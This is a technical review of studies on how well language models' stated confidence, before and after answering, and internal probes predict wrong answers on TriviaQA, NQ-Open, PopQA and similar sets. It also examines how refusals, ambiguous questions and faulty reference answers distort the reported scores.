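Even a perfect estimate of the model's chances on a question can't identify every wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question in the easy half of a set correctly, and a 30% chance for each question in the hard half. A perfectly calibrated signal based only on the question would be 0.9 for every easy question and 0.3 for every hard one, whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

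| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 answers to easy questions | 90 | 10 |
| 100 answers to hard questions | 30 | 70 |

The signal flags the hard half, which contains 70 of the 80 wrong answers (87.5%) and 30 of the 120 correct ones (25%). Because the signal is yes/no, its AUROC is (1 + 0.875 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.81. A signal that also uses the answer could reach 1, because it could give a low score to the ten wrong answers to easy questions.

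The Brier score shows this limit, since it can't fall below (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 2 = 0.15 for the question-only signal but would be 0 for a perfect answer signal. Expected calibration error is 0 for both signals, so it doesn't show the limit.

How much the limit matters depends on how consistent the model is. In the example from Taubenfeld and colleagues, where the success rates were 95% and 5%, a question-only signal reached 0.95.

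With randomness switched off, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the limit, so a question-only signal could in principle reach 1. In practice it may still do badly, because the model hasn't yet computed its answer. Kale ran all the models with randomness off, so the advantage of post-answer confidence in that comparison must come from something other than this limit.

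### Seven models, before and after

In July 2026, Kale tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The factual questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. Each model first estimated its percentage chance of answering correctly, under an instruction not to solve the problem. It then received the question again and answered it. Finally, in response to a separate prompt, it gave the probability that its answer was correct.

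These are the results for factual questions, averaged over three random splits of the data:

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-7B | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
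| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

AUROC rose by 0.04 in five of the models, by 0.06 in Qwen3-14B and by 0.08 in Llama. The standard deviations are between 0.04 and 0.07, so none of these gains is convincing alone. The rise in all seven models is better evidence, although the results aren't independent because the models answered questions from the same sets. Calibration improved a lot in Mistral-Nemo and somewhat in Llama, but hardly at all in GPT-5.4 and Claude.

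Kale concludes that answering first improves confidence estimates most in mathematics. For AUROC, that result depends on Claude, which rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.79. The other six models gained only 0.02 to 0.04 on mathematics, and each gained more on factual questions. The calibration results fit the conclusion better, since ECE on mathematics fell in all seven models, by 0.03 to 0.08.

On logic puzzles and common-sense questions, Claude's confidence was a worse predictor after answering than before, with AUROC falling from 0.77 to 0.70. This was the only drop among the 21 combinations of model and subject. *Metacognition in LLMs* cites a study in which long reasoning improved models' performance but made their self-assessment less accurate, and the same might have happened here.

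### How far to trust the small gain

The two prompts differ in content as well as timing. The prompt used before answering tells the model to think briefly about "reasoning complexity", the number of steps and possible failure modes. This is reasonable advice for a mathematics problem but of little use for recalling who wrote a novel. The prompt used after answering has no such list. Meyer and colleagues changed stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average by rewording the request, so some of the gain could come from the wording.

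Abstentions may also make post-answer confidence look like a better predictor. Kale marked a factual answer correct only if its normalised text exactly matched an accepted reference, so "I don't know" counted as wrong. A model can easily report low confidence after writing "I don't know", but to do so beforehand it would have had to predict that it would decline. Any resulting gain wouldn't help identify wrong answers that the model actually gave.

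Grading errors, by contrast, make the gain look smaller. If exact match made mistakes as often as in the study by Feng and colleagues, and those mistakes were unrelated to confidence, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.64, and a true gain of 0.10 as 0.035. The error rate in Kale's study may be much lower, since TriviaQA lists many accepted forms of each answer. But grading errors could be one reason why confidence stated after answering reached an AUROC of only 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Meyer and colleagues, who checked the apparent errors by hand, measured 0.94 for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.

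### English, Marathi and local knowledge

A second study, *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), appeared in October and covers GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English and Marathi, an Indian language. Its English results probably aren't a replication of the July results. On 750 TriviaQA questions, AUROC rose from 0.567 to 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.656 to 0.703 for Claude. Rounded to two decimals, these are the July figures for all three factual sets together, and the error margins also match. The mathematics figures match too, although the papers name different mathematics sets and print different prompts.

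The two papers therefore seem to share one set of measurements for these models, and the factual figures for the two frontier models may describe TriviaQA alone. Some of the logic results also conflict. Claude's ECE after answering is 0.27 in the July paper and 0.47 in the October paper, so answering improved its calibration in the first and worsened it in the second.

In new results, translating the TriviaQA questions into Marathi barely changed GPT-5.4's calibration. Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about 0.05 whether it stated its confidence before or after answering, so the translation didn't make either timing clearly better.

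The results were different for 201 questions that native speakers wrote from regional news, such as which part of the city of Nashik was the subject of a 2022 court order against felling trees. Native speakers also graded the answers, which avoids the problems of exact-match grading.

| Local Marathi questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
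| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Confidence stated before answering was almost useless for predicting which of the local questions the models would get wrong. Confidence stated afterward had an AUROC about 0.06 higher, a slightly larger gain than on TriviaQA, and an ECE 0.12 to 0.13 lower, whereas ECE barely changed on TriviaQA. One possible reason is that a question about a local event looks like any other, and the model's ignorance shows only when it tries to produce a name. But Kale notes that the local questions differ from the translated ones in several other ways, and there were only 201 questions.

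In the same study, two annotators sorted 200 wrong responses into gaps in knowledge, fabricated knowledge and faulty reasoning. Confidence generally fell after these answers, but the size of the change didn't differ significantly between the types (p = 0.37). The change, which Finlay and colleagues propose as a diagnostic, therefore didn't help to explain the errors in this study, though it may still help to predict them.

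### The same comparison inside the model

Ni and colleagues found a larger difference with a nonverbal signal. They trained a small separate network to predict correctness from the activations of Qwen3-8B. One version uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, and the other uses those from the generated response. The two versions therefore differ in both timing and position in the model, so this result concerns both the second and third meanings of the contrast.

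| Qwen3-8B | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics sets | 0.785 | 0.884 | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| Five factual sets, including PopQA | 0.650 | 0.725 | 0.268 | 0.104 |

The networks were trained only on mathematics problems, so the factual results also test how well they transfer to a new subject. The version that reads the response transferred much better, especially in calibration.

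The limit on question-only signals does apply here, because the researchers sampled the answers with some randomness. But they caution that the two versions also had different training targets. The version that states confidence before answering learned the average success rate on each question, while the version that states it afterward learned that rate for correct answers and zero for wrong ones. Some of the later version's advantage may come from its better target.

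Kale's probes on the five open models point the same way for factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.70 before answering and 0.76 after.

### When the extra cost matters

According to Kale, eliciting confidence after answering costs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as eliciting it before. The higher figure includes writing the answer, so the comparison is relevant only to systems that might not need to write one.

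According to the October study, a system that has to answer anyway pays for only one more request when it is asked for its confidence afterward. If that request costs about as much as asking beforehand would have, the timing makes almost no difference to the total cost.

For long answers, the delay can matter more than the price. Ni and colleagues timed their two networks on eight problems from each of five mathematics sets. The score from before the answer was available after 25 to 44 milliseconds. The score from after it took about one to four minutes, nearly all of which the model spent writing the answer. A factual answer of a few words would take far less time.

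The saving from measuring confidence before answering also has to outweigh the added errors. Across Kale's seven models, the average AUROC on factual questions was 0.61 before answering and 0.66 after. A yes/no signal with an AUROC of 0.61 could catch half of the questions a model would get wrong, but would also flag 28% of those it would get right. At 0.66, a signal that caught the same half would flag 18% of those it would get right. If flagging a question only triggers a cheap document search, the earlier signal may be good enough. If it sends the question to a person, the false alarms soon cost more than generating the answers would have.

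### The case for asking first

Some evidence suggests that answering makes models overconfident. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) proposes asking for confidence without an answer, hypothesizing that doing a task interferes with judging one's ability to do it. The prompt shows the model a group of questions and asks how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. The model answers them separately. On the multiple-choice sets MMLU and GPQA, this method reduced overconfidence and made the estimates track question difficulty more closely.

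This is compatible with Kale's AUROC results because the method addresses a different problem. A model's estimate that it can answer seven of ten questions may be perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show which three answers to distrust. The estimate could be useful for deciding whether to give a model a whole batch of work.

For single questions, confidence stated before answering appears to predict accuracy poorly in models that haven't been trained to estimate it. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026) tested ten models on five datasets and found that this confidence was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy before fine-tuning, an even weaker result than Kale's AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.67. Fine-tuning made it substantially more predictive in every model, so the information seems to be available from the question, but models don't reflect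 it in their stated confidence without training.

Stating confidence after answering doesn't guarantee a good judgement either. *Metacognition in LLMs* reports work by Cash and co-authors in which models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence based on how they had just performed.

### Where post-answer confidence comes from

If answering helps, the model must gain information from the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the point at which this happens, mainly using Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The model answered a question, then received a prompt with the question, its answer, a line break and instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes. The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model named the class.

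The model could compute its confidence at the final colon, when it has to report a number, or it could do so as soon as it has processed the answer and retrieve the result later. The model processes text from left to right, so at the line break right after the answer it hasn't yet processed the request for a rating. Any sign of confidence at that point therefore can't be a response to the request.

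Probes were trained to predict the confidence class that the model would later state. A probe at the line break after the answer explained about 75% of the variation in stated confidence (an R² of 0.75), compared with only about 20% at the last token before the answer. Most of what determines the stated confidence therefore isn't yet readable when the model is about to answer.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also intervened in the activations:

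- Adding a "high confidence" direction at the line break raised the stated confidence, and adding a "low confidence" direction reduced it. The same change had no effect at the next token or at the token just before the answer.
- When they replaced the input for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, confidence dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of it.
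- When they copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence case didn't have this effect.
- Preventing the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than a control. With a short prompt, preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of the reported numbers, against about 10% for the control.

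These results support the second possibility. The model gathers information from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when giving a number. The partial effects suggest that the information also travels by other routes. The main findings also held for mathematics and multiple-choice questions and in Qwen 2.5 7B, and most held in a model that reasons before answering.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the stored signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. They show that the signal doesn't just summarize how probable the answer's words were, since six measures of word probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence.

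However, the R² of 0.75 measures how well the activations predict the model's stated confidence, which may itself be wrong. Stated confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average word probability, a much simpler signal. The additional evaluation, whatever it consists of, therefore didn't make stated confidence the better predictor of wrong answers. The researchers also never asked for confidence before the answer, so their study doesn't show what such a number would be based on.

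### Does the number depend on whether the answer is true?

A model's confidence can depend on its answer without depending on whether the answer is correct. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Wired for Overconfidence*, using wrong answers such as Qwen2.5-3B's claim that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. They replaced the answer in the model's turn before asking for its confidence, left everything else unchanged, and measured how strongly the model favoured high confidence numbers (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30). For the original wrong answers, this score averaged about 10.

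| Replacement | Example | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| The correct answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated words of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

The model's confidence fell by nearly the same amount every time. The model was about as unsure of Feilden's actual occupation as of the claim that it was "board game". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the part of the network they studied responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

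The way they chose the examples limits what we can conclude about confidence in general. They kept only wrong answers for which inserting the truth sharply reduced confidence, and set aside those for which it raised confidence. The fall of 8.50 for correct answers is therefore a result of the selection, and only the similar falls for the other replacements are informative. When they analysed the cases in which the truth had raised confidence, the ten most important components were all different from the ten found in the first analysis. So the model does sometimes respond to the truth, but through different components. The test also used only one model, with 3 billion parameters.

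Even so, the "board game" result is hard to reconcile with Kumaran and colleagues' proposal that the model evaluates how well an answer fits its question. Gemma 3 27B is nine times larger than Qwen2.5-3B and may do something the smaller model can't. The selected cases could also be the ones where such an evaluation fails.

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, name "answer-independence" as a primary cause of overconfidence, meaning that a model's stated confidence depends little on its answer. They compared the distributions of stated confidence when the model had a correct answer in its context and when it had a wrong one. The two were almost identical for most questions but differed considerably for a minority. The tokens expressing confidence also depended much less on the answer than on the question.

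This seems at first to conflict with the finding that confidence is stored right after the answer. Storage could explain part of the second result, since a model that has already stored its confidence at the line break has little need to use the answer again. But it probably can't explain all of it, because Seo and colleagues also used methods that trace indirect influence through other tokens. It also doesn't explain why correct and wrong answers usually received the same confidence.

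The findings fit together better if confidence depends on the answer's content but often only weakly on whether the answer is correct. In experiments on Gemma, removing the answer's content sharply lowers confidence. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one often makes little difference, so much of the confidence must come from other properties of the answer, such as whether it sounds plausible or whether the model gave it.

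Three other studies support this reading. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question sets and found that the models gave plausible wrong answers nearly the same confidence as correct ones when the researchers supplied both. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares confidence in the same answer when it appears in the model's turn and in the user's, and its title states the finding. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using multiple-choice questions.

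Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that a model may rely on whatever is in the prompt when it is unsure. For example, a model asked "What is your confidence that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980?" may treat the year as evidence if it has no better information. If so, showing a model its own answer would raise its confidence most on the questions it knows least about.

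Stated confidence does seem to depend slightly on whether the answer is correct, though. Post-answer confidence distinguished wrong answers from correct ones slightly better than pre-answer confidence in all seven of Kale's models, and this improvement would not be expected if confidence were unrelated to the answer. The gain of about 0.05 is roughly what one would expect if stated confidence mostly reflected the question and the model's commitment, and only slightly reflected the quality of the answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similarly small effect of answer quality on reasoning tasks, where the within-question discrimination of stated percentages was only 56%. Kale collected one answer per question, so the corresponding figure for factual recall is unknown.

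## Why do results differ between factual question sets?

Question sets differ in how often models decline to answer, how obscure or ambiguous the questions are, and how reliable the reference answers are. Any of these can change which signal looks better. Refusals matter most on PopQA, where Llama-3.1-8B declined 43% of the questions, compared with 5% on TriviaQA, so a detector can do well on PopQA largely by distinguishing refusals from answers.

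### Three models on three question sets

Ji and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA, with 1,000 test questions per set. A judge model compared one low-randomness reply per question with the reference answers. Wrong answers counted as hallucinations and refusals as non-hallucinations.

A logistic regression turned the verbal and semantic uncertainty scores, each based on ten sampled replies, into a chance of hallucination:

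P(hallucination) = σ(w₀ + w₁ × semantic uncertainty + w₂ × verbal uncertainty)

The weights w are learned, so they can be positive or negative. Verbal uncertainty covers any doubt in the wording, including doubts about the question, hedges on the answer and refusals. These are the AUROCs for each score alone and for both together:

| Question set | Model | Semantic | Verbal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
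| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
| NQ-Open | Llama | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| NQ-Open | Mistral | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 |
| NQ-Open | Qwen | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
| PopQA | Llama | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| PopQA | Mistral | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| PopQA | Qwen | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

Semantic uncertainty was the better signal on every set for Llama, while verbal uncertainty was better on every set for Qwen, narrowly on TriviaQA and by a wide margin on PopQA. Mistral's results were split. The better signal therefore depends on the model as well as the questions.

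Combining the two signals gave the highest AUROC in eight of the nine cases, but its lead over the better single signal was at most 0.045 and often below 0.01. An AUROC of 0.79 from 1,000 questions with about 200 hallucinated answers has a margin of error of roughly 0.04. The published table has no paired confidence intervals, so the smaller differences between signals may be due to chance.

For Llama, the researchers also compared their detector with two probes that use only the question. The first, from *Semantic Entropy Probes*, predicts whether semantic entropy will be high or low. It had AUROCs of 0.67 on TriviaQA, 0.54 on NQ-Open and 0.70 on PopQA. The second predicts EigenScore, a measure of how widely the answers spread in the model's internal representation, and had AUROCs of 0.65, 0.56 and 0.59 on the same sets. The combined detector scored far higher than either probe, but it also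 used ten sampled replies. A fairer comparison is with the version of the detector that uses only the question, which beat the semantic entropy probe by 0.07, 0.03 and 0.05.

### Accuracy compared with a constant guess

Ji and colleagues also report accuracy, but the figures for Llama are close to what a detector would get by always guessing "not hallucinated".

The paper gives two sets of hallucination rates for Llama, and either could serve as the baseline. One comes from a breakdown of replies into refusals, hallucinations and correct answers, and the other from a later experiment on reducing hallucinations.

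| Llama-3.1-8B | Constant guess, from the breakdown | Constant guess, from the later experiment | Semantic | Verbal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 79.7% | 76.7% | 81.1% | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| NQ-Open | 71.7% | 59.8% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 70.3% |
| PopQA | 82.8% | 66.3% | 81.2% | 81.0% | 81.1% |

The detectors beat the first baseline by at most 1.4 percentage points on TriviaQA and did slightly worse than a constant guess on the other two sets. They beat the second baseline by up to 15 points.

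The first baseline fits the other results better. Verbal uncertainty had an accuracy of 71.2% on NQ-Open. To reach that from 59.8%, a yes/no flag with no false alarms would have to catch 28% of the hallucinations, which implies an AUROC of 0.64, but the reported AUROC was 0.54. Probably about 72% of the test replies were not hallucinated and the detector almost never flagged anything.

This inference assumes that the breakdown describes the test questions. If it does, none of the Llama detectors was clearly more accurate than always making the same guess, though they could still rank replies by risk.

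For Qwen and Mistral, only the rates from the later experiment are reported, and they may not match the test questions either. If they do match, a constant guess would be correct for 55.2% of Qwen's PopQA replies, while semantic uncertainty classified 71.7% correctly. By the same reasoning, a gain that large would need an AUROC of about 0.68, but the reported AUROC was 0.53.

### Obscure subjects and refusals

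PopQA contains many questions about little-known people, places and works. Ji and colleagues don't break their results down by how well known the subject is, but the overall rates suggest the models knew much less about the subjects in PopQA. In the later experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 24% of PopQA questions. The table gives the other rates from that experiment, including those for a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

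| Model | Declined: TriviaQA / NQ-Open / PopQA | Hallucinated: TriviaQA / NQ-Open / PopQA | Correlation of verbal and semantic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% / 9% / 43% | 23% / 40% / 34% | 0.59 / 0.38 / 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 2% / 6% / 15% | 30% / 52% / 58% | 0.46 / 0.24 / 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% / 8% / 37% | 38% / 62% / 45% | 0.57 / 0.31 / 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% / 4% / 14% | 12% / 36% / 41% | 0.71 / 0.49 / 0.59 |

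Every model declined to answer most often on PopQA, but the rates varied widely. The larger Llama answered more questions correctly than the smaller one (45% against 24%) and declined a third as often, yet it hallucinated more. A model can therefore have a lower hallucination rate on PopQA because it declines more often, even if it answers fewer questions correctly.

When a model repeatedly refuses to answer a question, its responses score high on verbal uncertainty but low on semantic uncertainty. This helps explain why the two signals are nearly unrelated on PopQA in the smaller Llama and in Qwen. In the larger Llama, which declined less often, the correlation was 0.59. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral also declined only 15% of the questions and its correlation was 0.15.

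In the breakdown for Llama-3.1-8B, "always declined" means that the low-randomness reply and all the samples were refusals, and "partly declined" means that at least one sample gave an answer.

| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71.6% | 59.5% | 26.9% |
| Hallucinated | 20.3% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Partly declined | 6.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| Always declined | 1.4% | 3.2% | 31.0% |

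By this count, the assessed reply was a refusal for 56% of PopQA questions and 8% of TriviaQA questions. The PopQA share is higher than the 43% in the later experiment, possibly because the prompts differed.

### How much a detector gains from noticing refusals

Imagine a detector that only checks whether a reply is a refusal, and flags every reply that isn't. It catches all the hallucinations, because a refusal can't be one, and raises a false alarm for every correct answer. It says nothing about which answers to distrust. Its AUROC follows from the yes/no shortcut:

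AUROC = 1 − (share correct) / (2 × share not hallucinated)

For Llama on PopQA, this is 1 − 26.9 / (2 × 82.8) = 0.84. The table compares this imaginary detector's AUROC with the one reported for verbal uncertainty. The Llama figures use the breakdown of replies, while those for Mistral and Qwen use the rates from the later experiment and are rougher.

| Refusals only / verbal uncertainty | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
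|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 / 0.72 | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 / 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.76 |

On TriviaQA, verbal uncertainty did much better than detecting refusals, so it must have helped to separate wrong answers from correct ones. On PopQA, detecting refusals would have beaten verbal uncertainty and the combined detector for both Llama and Qwen. The good results of verbal uncertainty and the combined detector on PopQA may therefore show little about how well either finds wrong answers.

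For Qwen on PopQA, the regression probably gave verbal uncertainty a negative weight, so that more confident wording predicted hallucination. This reverses the expected relationship, and the likely reason is that refusals express the most doubt but count as non-hallucinations. With a positive weight, even if every hallucination scored higher on verbal uncertainty than every correct answer, hallucinations would also have to score higher than refusals in nearly two-thirds of pairs to reach the AUROC of 0.76, which is hard to believe.

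Treating confident replies as more likely to be hallucinated than doubtful ones would be sensible for this test, because most of the doubtful replies in the data contain no answer at all. But the same rule would be useless to someone reading a hedged answer, since it would rate "It's Bournemouth" as more suspicious than "maybe Bournemouth". Ji and colleagues note that doubtful replies that still give an answer were rare in the original output.

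### Reading the signal at the question or the answer

The third meaning of the contrast is where in the model researchers read the signal. Ji and colleagues tested this separately by training probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether verbal or semantic uncertainty would be high or low. One version read the activations at the last token of the question, and the other read them at the last token of the answer. The researchers then measured how well each prediction identified hallucinations.

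| AUROC | Verbal, question token | Verbal, answer token | Semantic, question token | Semantic, answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.685 | 0.686 | 0.669 | 0.740 |
| NQ-Open | 0.509 | 0.506 | 0.541 | 0.613 |
| PopQA | 0.360 | 0.342 | 0.702 | 0.699 |

Probing before or after the answer made almost no difference for verbal uncertainty. This is unsurprising, because the probe predicts the average doubt over ten sampled replies, and that average is the same whichever reply the model gives. Semantic uncertainty is also measured over ten replies, yet probing after the answer raised its AUROC by 0.07 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Activations after the answer may show more clearly how uncertain the model was, or they may carry information about whether that particular answer is correct. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

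On PopQA, the semantic probe did no better when it was given the answer. The question alone may show whether the model will decline to answer. Repeated refusals have low semantic uncertainty, and predicting that low uncertainty counts toward the probe's score.

Earlier detection has a practical advantage even when it isn't more accurate. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models and found that where probes could detect hallucinations, they could do so before the model generated anything. But in every model above 410 million parameters, output confidence detected hallucinations better than the probe did. Below 400 million parameters, probes found no signal at any position.

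### Why the verbal probe scored below chance on PopQA

An AUROC of 0.36 means that hallucinations usually got lower verbal uncertainty scores than other replies. The way refusals are counted could cause this, and the breakdown of replies can be used to test that explanation.

Let a be the chance that a hallucination scores higher than a correct answer, and b the chance that it scores higher than a refusal. On PopQA, 26.9% of replies were correct and 55.9% were refusals, so

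AUROC = (26.9a + 55.9b) / 82.8

If refusals always scored highest, b would be 0 and the AUROC could not exceed 0.32, even with a perfect ranking of the answers. A signal that works well on answers could therefore still produce an AUROC of 0.36.

The corresponding equation for TriviaQA is (71.6a + 8.1b) / 79.7 = 0.685. If a and b are the same for both sets, the two equations give a = 0.74 and b = 0.18. These values are believable, and they would mean that a wrong answer usually comes with more doubt than a correct one but rarely with more than a refusal. The same probe could then have an AUROC of 0.68 on TriviaQA and 0.36 on PopQA just because the number of refusals differs.

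Two unknowns can nearly always be fitted to two results, so NQ-Open is the real test of the fitted values. Given its mix of replies, they predict an AUROC of 0.65, but the actual result was 0.51. Refusals can therefore explain the PopQA score but not the NQ-Open score, which would require a to be only about 0.58. Something else must make wrong answers on NQ-Open harder to tell from correct ones.

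This is again an inference. It assumes that a higher score means more doubt and that a and b don't change between TriviaQA and PopQA. One piece of evidence for it is that when the regression determined the direction, verbal uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.62 for Llama on PopQA, close to the 0.64 that comes from reversing the probe's ranking.

### Ambiguous questions

Many of the Google queries in NQ-Open have more than one reasonable reading. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) give the example "Who is the richest club in the championship?", which is also the title of their paper. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, but the reference answer is Manchester City. The question doesn't specify the competition, the year or what counts as rich. Answering without hedging may be reasonable under one reading, but the answer counts as a confident hallucination if the reference answer follows another.

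Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to label questions as fully specified or underspecified. It labeled 15.9% of a TriviaQA sample as underspecified, the lowest share of the four sets they tested, which included Natural Questions. The highest share was 53.4%, in FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions. The labels are rough, since they matched existing annotations 71% of the time, and 77% on a smaller set that an expert had checked.

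The researchers then had a language model rewrite the underspecified questions, keeping the reference answers the same. The scores below measure how many words an answer shares with the reference:

| Underspecified questions from | GPT-4o, original / rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original / rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% / 57.3% | 38.8% / 50.0% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% / 83.6% | 76.0% / 74.4% |

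Many apparent errors on Natural Questions disappeared when a model rewrote the questions to make their meaning explicit. The effect was smaller on TriviaQA, where it was slightly reversed for Gemini. These results are upper limits on the effect of clarification, because the rewriting model had access to the correct answers. The rewritten questions shared few words with those answers but could still have contained hints.

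Some errors on NQ-Open are therefore due more to ambiguity in the question than to gaps in the model's knowledge. This would explain why both signals did worse there than on TriviaQA for all three models that Ji and colleagues tested. Nobody has checked whether the hallucinations that verbal uncertainty missed on NQ-Open were mostly on ambiguous questions.

The best direct evidence concerns uncertainty signals other than wording. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested six measures based on token probabilities or repeated sampling. The error rate rose strongly with semantic entropy on clear questions, but was similar at low and high semantic entropy on ambiguous ones.

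The results also differ by question set. With Qwen3-14B, semantic entropy had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.64 on TriviaQA and 0.42 on AmbigQA, a version of Natural Questions that lists several acceptable answers when a question has more than one reading. For all six measures together, the ratios were 0.79 and 0.56. AmbigQA accepts any of the listed answers, so its lower ratios can't simply be the result of grading against a single reading.

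One example is the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The game has 256 levels, but its difficulty stops increasing after level 21, so both numbers are acceptable. Because the model's sampled answers disagreed, a predictor based on semantic entropy gave its answer a 74% chance of being wrong. Adjusting for ambiguity reduced that estimate to nearly zero.

The adjustment is harder to interpret. On TriviaQA, adjusting with an estimate of ambiguity raised the ratio for semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.76, but adjusting with the actual labels raised it only to 0.67. If the gain came only from knowing about ambiguity, the actual labels should have helped at least as much. The estimate comes from a model trained on uncertainty measures, so it probably contains other information about errors.

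The share of questions counted as ambiguous also depends heavily on who labels them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite figures of more than 50% for natural queries and about 16% for TriviaQA. But in their own TriviaQA data, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 85.7% of the clear questions, 79.9% of the ambiguous ones and 82.9% overall, which implies that nearly half the questions were labelled ambiguous. The same calculation gives about 45% for AmbigQA. The kind of ambiguity may therefore matter more than the amount. A loosely worded trivia question can still have one obvious answer, as the small effect of rewriting suggests.

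### Faulty reference answers

Some replies count as hallucinations although the model was right. Ji and colleagues looked at hallucinations with low semantic uncertainty, where the model had given much the same answer every time, and found several mistakes of this kind:

- Asked what the scientific term "fission" means, Llama described the splitting of an atomic nucleus. The reference answers were "Split" and the titles of an album and a song with that name.
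- Asked what type of bird plovers are, it answered Charadriiformes, the order they belong to. The reference was "waders".
- Asked which yacht won a race around the Isle of Wight in 1851, it correctly answered "America". The reference list contained names for the United States, and the judge rejected the reply.

When a confident, correct answer is mislabeled as a hallucination, it lowers the measured performance of both verbal and semantic uncertainty, because both give it a low score. A signal that wrongly gave it a high score would appear to perform better. Ji and colleagues don't say how common such cases are, so their effect on the AUROCs is unknown.

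Ambiguity and faulty references can also occur together. One TriviaQA question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". These are two pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Wagner and was marked wrong because the reference lists only Mendelssohn.

Questions generated from databases have a related problem, because a database may list only one of several correct answers. For example, it may give Daniel Bernoulli's field as physics, though he also worked in mathematics and medicine. PopQA is built from Wikidata, so some of its questions may have this problem. If correct answers to one type of question are often marked wrong for this reason, a detector can learn to flag that type without learning to detect hallucinations.

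### Predicting errors from the question alone

The Bernoulli example comes from Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They argue that detectors often learn which questions are hard instead of which ones a particular model can answer. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a detector can do well just by recognising history questions. It would flag the model's answer about Abraham Lincoln as a likely hallucination even if the model could answer most questions about him correctly.

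The form of a question can also help predict whether the answer will be wrong. On the Mintaka question set, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 73% of yes/no questions and 40% of questions with a numerical answer. Questions that depend on the current date, such as "How old is Barack Obama?", also tend to produce errors.

To measure these shortcuts, the researchers developed the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). It works as follows:

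1. Llama-3-8B answers every question, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
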